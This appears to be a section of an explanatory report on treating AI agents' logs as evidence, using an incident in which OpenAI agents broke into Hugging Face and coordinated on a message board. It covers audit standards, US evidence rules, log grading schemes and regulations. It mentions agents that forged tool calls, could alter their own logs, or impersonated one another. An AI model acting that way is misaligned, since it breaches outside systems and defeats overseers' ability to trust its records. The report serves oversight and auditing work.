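Investigators should preserve outside records first, copying logs while others stop the agents and before anyone wipes a machine. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and it copied the main message board the same day. Its response also included reinstalling compromised machines, which can destroy uncopied evidence. Other companies delete logs on their own schedules, so investigators should ask them on the first day to preserve the logs. Sometimes a copy already exists. For example, Hugging Face had sent the files from the public repositories to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where subscribers can still retrieve them.

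The next task is to classify every record by who wrote it, who stored it, and when the agents could first have altered it. Most entries in OpenAI's table of events give a time to the minute but don't name the log they came from, so a reader can't tell which entries come from a server that the agents controlled. Adding a column that names each entry's source log would fix this.

Investigators can then build the timeline from outside records, using the companies' own accounts where the underlying logs are unavailable. For the main day of the attack, it might begin like this:

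| Time (UTC) | Event | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face worker discloses internal settings | OpenAI gives the time; Hugging Face confirms the disclosure |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a worker | OpenAI gives the time; Hugging Face confirms that agents ran code |
| 11 July, 17:01:52 | The first catalogued file appears in a public repository | HiddenLayer's own timestamp |
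| 11 July, afternoon | About 700 agents are taking part | Transcripts and messages held by OpenAI |

HiddenLayer's first timestamp is 55 minutes after the command in OpenAI's table, as expected if the agents ran code before uploading its output. These times also help date the agents' actions, because the transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions and Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them.

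The agents' records come last, to fill in what the outside records lack, such as who shared a credential with whom. Each added entry should keep a label showing whether outside records support it, contradict it or don't cover it. If records conflict, both versions stay in the timeline until another record resolves the conflict. In this case, the figure of 700 agents and the scoring motive would both carry the label "OpenAI's records only", with HiddenLayer's files listed as partial support for the motive.

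## Reporting the finding to auditors, regulators and courts

A label such as "OpenAI's records only" is enough in an investigator's timeline, but a board member, regulator or judge may read only two sentences of the findings. Those sentences have to state who wrote the record, what it establishes and what nobody checked.

### One event, three findings

Suppose the policy check in the upload example runs as a service on the host, outside the agent's reach, so that both the harness and the check log the refusal. The surviving records determine how strongly an auditor can word the finding.

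| Records available | Model finding |
|---|---|
| The system's log alone | "The harness's log, which the agent could alter, contains an entry that the policy check blocked an upload of customers.csv at 14:02 UTC on 3 March. The auditor found no other record of the refusal and cannot determine whether the file left the company." |
| The system's log and an outside record | "The harness's log and the policy check's own log both contain a refusal of this upload at 14:02. If the agent did not control the host, the check refused the request. The auditor did not establish whether the file left by another route." |
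| An outside record and a confirmed effect | "The policy check's own log contains the refusal. The storage service gave the auditor its list of uploads from 14:00 on 3 March to 14:00 on 4 March, which contains none from the company's accounts or network addresses. If both records are accurate and complete, the check refused the request and no upload from those accounts or addresses reached the service in that period. The auditor did not examine other services." |

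The first finding states only what the log contains. If it said "The system blocked the upload", the auditor would be vouching for the log entry. The second finding depends on the assumption that the agent did not control the host, which a reader can investigate. The third is the strongest, and it is the longest because it has to specify the service, accounts and period that the evidence covers. It relies on accounts and addresses because a search for the file's fingerprint would miss a compressed copy.

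Editors who shorten a finding tend to cut its conditions first, but cutting the file name or the exact time is safer. A report that calls a log "verified" should also say what was checked. If the auditor checked only the signature, the report should state that the entries match what the harness signed.

### How financial auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors routinely have to judge a company by records the company keeps. The international standard on audit evidence is ISA 500, and the UK's Financial Reporting Council publishes a national version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020). In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of listed companies, and the PCAOB's *AS 1105* covers the same subject. These standards don't bind someone who audits an AI agent, but their ranking of evidence transfers well:

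- Evidence from an independent outside source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company.
- Internal evidence is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it.
- Evidence that auditors obtain themselves is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly.
- Originals are more reliable than copies or conversions.

In the upload example, the harness's log and the policy check's log both come from inside the company. The check's log ranks higher because the agent can't alter it, and the storage service's list ranks higher still. That list loses some of its advantage if the operator downloads it and passes it on. A recent addition to AS 1105 covers this case by requiring the auditor to find out how the company received and kept the electronic information, and then to test either the information for changes or the company's controls over it. According to the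 PCAOB (2025), the requirement applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

The ranking has exceptions. The FRC warns that an independent source may be unreliable if it lacks the relevant knowledge. A storage service's records can show which files arrived, but not whether an employee approved them. Under AS 1105, an auditor must also consider any disclaimer attached to outside evidence, such as a cloud provider's warning that its access log may omit some requests.

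The PCAOB says that more evidence of the same kind does not make up for poor quality. Five dashboards fed by one harness therefore don't amount to an outside record. Asking the company's staff is also not enough to show that a control worked, and an agent's explanation of its own conduct deserves at least as much caution.

Auditors also choose where to start according to the error they are looking for. In the FRC's example of a company's unpaid bills, checking the recorded bills can reveal invented ones, but to find missing ones the auditor has to start from later payments, unpaid invoices or suppliers' statements. Similarly, an auditor looking for unlogged emails has to start from the emails the mail gateway delivered. If two sources conflict, AS 1105 requires the auditor to work to resolve the conflict and consider its effect on the rest of the audit. One false "blocked" entry should therefore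 reduce confidence in the other entries by the same writer.

The international standard, ISA 500, may change. The IAASB, the board that writes the international standards, invites comments on a revised version until 15 December 2026 in *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. Its *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final version.

### Admissibility and weight in US courts

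A court can consider a log even if the agent could write to it. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, admissibility and weight are separate questions. The judge decides whether the jury may consider the log. If the judge admits it, the jury decides how much to believe it, and the other side can still present evidence that it is unreliable.

*Hearsay* is a statement that a person made outside the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. The rules generally exclude it, with many exceptions. A program that automatically writes "blocked" is not a person, and in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth generated automatically were not hearsay. It is less clear how far that reasoning extends to a language model's account of what it did. An employee's note that "I approved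 this upload" is a person's statement, so it needs an exception if the company offers it to prove the approval. If an opponent offers it against the company, the rules normally treat it as the company's own statement and don't exclude it as hearsay.

The business records exception, Rule 803(6), admits a record made at about the time of the event by someone with knowledge of it, or from information that person supplied. Keeping such records must be a regular practice of the business. The opponent can defeat the exception by showing that the record's source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as an ordinary business record because its main use was in litigation. Employees' routine approval notes are therefore more likely to qualify than a summary the company writes after a complaint.

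A related exception, Rule 803(7), allows a party to use a missing entry as evidence that something did not happen, if the business regularly recorded such events. An operator might use it to argue that no upload took place. The opponent could respond with evidence that the agent was able to delete entries or bypass the recorder.

Authentication under Rule 901 requires enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party claims. For a log, a witness can describe the system that produced it and show that the system gives accurate results. Under Rule 902, a qualified person can also certify some electronic records in writing and use a digital fingerprint to show that a copy matches the original.

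The name displayed on a message may be false. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, a commentary on the Hugging Face break-in, the lawyer Losey describes an agent that suspected another of impersonating someone on the shared message board. The agents discussed signing their messages. Attributing a message to a particular agent may therefore require the server's connection records as well as the displayed name.

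In *United States v. Bonallo* (1988), a bank-fraud case, a federal appeals court held that the mere possibility of altering computer data does not make records untrustworthy. A party challenging an agent's log may have stronger grounds, such as transcripts in which the same agent forged tool calls. A judge might then exclude the log, or admit it, and the jury might give it little weight. So a buyer can't assume a jury would believe a vendor's logs just because the vendor promises they are "court-admissible."

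Operators can prepare by keeping with each log the recorder's version and settings, the permissions in force, and the name of someone who can explain how the recorder works. Losey would also preserve the work of any AI tool that helped to reconstruct the incident. Courts outside the United States apply their own rules of evidence, so an operator with customers in several countries needs local legal advice.

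### Two grading schemes, one log

Numerical grades can help readers compare logs, but two recent schemes give very different results for the same one.

Nian and colleagues propose a four-level integrity scale in *Auditable Agents*: no protection (0), append-only (1), hash-chained (2) and signed (3). The top level is meant to let another party check the record without relying on the system that produced it.

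Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes:

- *Principal* is about who controls the auditor, from self-review (0) to an auditor appointed and paid by a third party with enforceable access (3).
- *Substrate* is about what the AI components of the audit share with the audited system, from the same model and tools (0) to no shared learned component (3).
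- *Evidence* is about who could have changed the records unnoticed. The agent's own report gets 0, and a log that the operator or model provider can still alter gets 1. Signed records with checkpoints held by an outside witness get 2. Records produced in a hardware-attested environment, with the same signatures and witness, get 3.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an adversary needs only one weak axis to get an undeserved good result.

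Suppose a harness chains its log entries and signs each batch, but the agent can alter the harness and use its key, and nobody outside the system holds a checkpoint. The table starts with an unprotected file, followed by this log and successive improvements to it, and ends with a record made by another writer.

| Record | Integrity level (Nian and colleagues) | Evidence grade (Ghanem and Al-Bander) |
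|---|---|---|
| Plain text file that the agent can edit | 0 | 0 |
| Signed log from a harness that the agent can alter | 3 | 0 |
| The same log with the harness and key out of the agent's reach | 3 | 1 |
| The same log with an outside witness | 3 | 2 |
| The same log with the recorder also in an attested environment | 3 | 3 |
| Storage service's ordinary upload list, unsigned | 0 or 1 | At most 1 |

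The signed log in the second row gets the top integrity level but the bottom evidence grade, because the integrity scale measures how the file is protected after signing, while the evidence grade depends on who could have produced a false file. Integrity is only one of the five properties that Nian and colleagues require for an audit, so their scale isn't meant as a complete verdict. A high integrity level also can't make up for a missing field. A log with no field for approvals, for example, can't show whether an action was approved.

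In the last row, both schemes give a low grade to the storage service's list, the record that would best show whether the file arrived. Ghanem and Al-Bander define the evidence axis by whether the audited party, its provider or its host could alter the record undetected, which should favour the list. But under their grading procedure, only signed and witnessed records score 2. A report that uses either scheme should therefore identify who or what wrote each record, separately from the grade.

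Neither scale measures completeness. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring system that stopped reading each web page after 8,388,608 bytes. It could compute and sign a correct fingerprint of a truncated page, and that record could still reach evidence grade 3. They therefore require a *declared scope* alongside the grades, stating whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excluded and why. For an agent's log, the scope might be "all tool calls through the harness from 1 to 31 March, excluding programs started from the shell".

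They also calculate how many faults different audits would catch. In one audit, a regulator appoints the auditor, who uses unrelated tools but has only logs that the operator can rewrite. This audit catches 86% of one kind of fault visible in such logs and all of another, but no case in which an operator rewrote the log afterwards. The figures come from assumed values, and the zero for rewritten logs is built into the model, but they illustrate why a more independent auditor can't compensate for writable evidence.

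Auditors should grade each finding on the records behind it, because one overall grade for an investigation can mislead. The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI would probably get 0 or 1 on this scheme, because OpenAI supplied the records and one of its models read most of the transcripts. That grade would understate the evidence for the finding that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which Hugging Face's own records support.

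### What current rules require

Most rules that apply to agents' logs require logging or protected storage, but none of the binding rules below requires a second party to write a record.

| Provision | What it covers | Does it name an independent writer? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | No | Providers, from the postponed dates |
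| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers must keep those logs if they control them | No | Providers, from the same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Organizations using the systems must keep the logs they control | No | Deployers, from the same dates |
| NIST SP 800-53, AU-9 | Protection of audit records against unauthorized access, change and deletion | No | US federal agencies |
| NIST SP 800-53, AU-9(2) | Storage of audit records on a physically different system | No, only separate storage | US federal agencies, for high-impact systems |
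| NIST concept paper on agent identity, February 2026 | How agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way | No | Nobody |
| IETF draft on transcripts, from Birkholz and colleagues | A format for signed agent transcripts | No | Nobody |
| IETF draft on an auditing architecture | Records from users, agents and services, with a separate auditing service | Yes | Nobody |

The EU provisions apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so many office and coding agents are not covered. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, an amending law adopted in June 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. They note that Article 12 requires automatic logging but not tamper-evidence. An operator could therefore comply with the wording of Article 12 while keeping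 a log that the agent can edit, although other parts of the Act, such as its cybersecurity requirements, might still matter.

AU-9 is a control in the catalogue for federal systems published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which private firms can adopt voluntarily. Its enhancement AU-9(2) requires agencies to store audit records on another system, at a frequency each agency sets. This protects stored entries from an AI agent that takes over its own machine, but the harness can still be the only program that writes them. In the concept paper, NIST's cybersecurity centre asks the public about tamper-proof logging but does not require it.

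*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is the most explicit text on independent writers, but one of the weakest legally. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that the user, the agent and the outside service each record their own part of an interaction. The service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. They also allow the agent's host process to act as the recorder, but warn that the recorder could then collude with the agent. Their remedy is either an independent recorder, which adds another writer, or registration with an outside append-only log, which does not.

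The draft is an individual submission, intended as information rather than a standard, and it expires on 19 November 2026. It does not resolve the case of a service that refuses to record what happened. A contract that cites the draft would need to specify the version and copy the relevant duties into its own text.

### Lighter duties or a second writer

*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the maker of a logging tool on a European Commission forum, argues that the Act effectively requires records that outsiders can check without trusting the operator, not just stored logs. The post does not represent the Commission's view. Its argument is reasonable as policy, since disputes tend to arise when people have stopped trusting the operator, but Article 12's wording doesn't require such records. The post proposes a numbered, signed receipt for every action. An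 outsider could check the signatures and detect a missing number, but couldn't detect an action that the operator's system never numbered.

Staff time is usually a stronger argument than computing time against requiring a second writer everywhere. Somebody has to write comparison rules for each log format and investigate the mismatches, including false alarms like those in the Hearsay study. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record.

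A second record also creates another copy of private data, and matching the two records can expose more than either does alone. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that services sharing an identifier can use it to link a user's activities. They suggest encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it, or using a different one for each service. When an agent drafts unsent text or sorts a user's own photographs, the extra data may do more harm than an occasional false log entry.

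Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum grade of 1 on every axis for low-risk uses and 2 for high-risk uses, but call these grades placeholders. Even the low-risk minimum excludes a log that the agent can edit unnoticed. The high-risk minimum adds an outside witness, who holds checkpoints but writes no entries, so a system with a single writer could meet it.

The argument for a second writer is strongest when an irreversible action can harm someone outside the company. Without another record, that person can't show that a log written by the operator's system omitted the decisive event. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that people should be able to trace an agent's consequential actions to a human, keep them within what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards. It found few documented deployments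 that reliably make all three possible.

An operator required to record an agent's payments, email deliveries and uploads would not necessarily need to build a new recorder, because banks, mail gateways and storage services already record them. The operator's duty could be to make sure that these parties keep their records long enough and will release them to an auditor. If no outside record exists, as with a refusal that never left the company's machines, the operator would need a recorder outside the agent's reach and someone outside the company to hold its checkpoints.

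For everything else, a rule could require operators to state who wrote each log, who could alter it and what it leaves out. This would cost little and would not require operators to collect more personal data. A customer could then tell from the operator's statement that a "blocked" entry came from software the agent could change.
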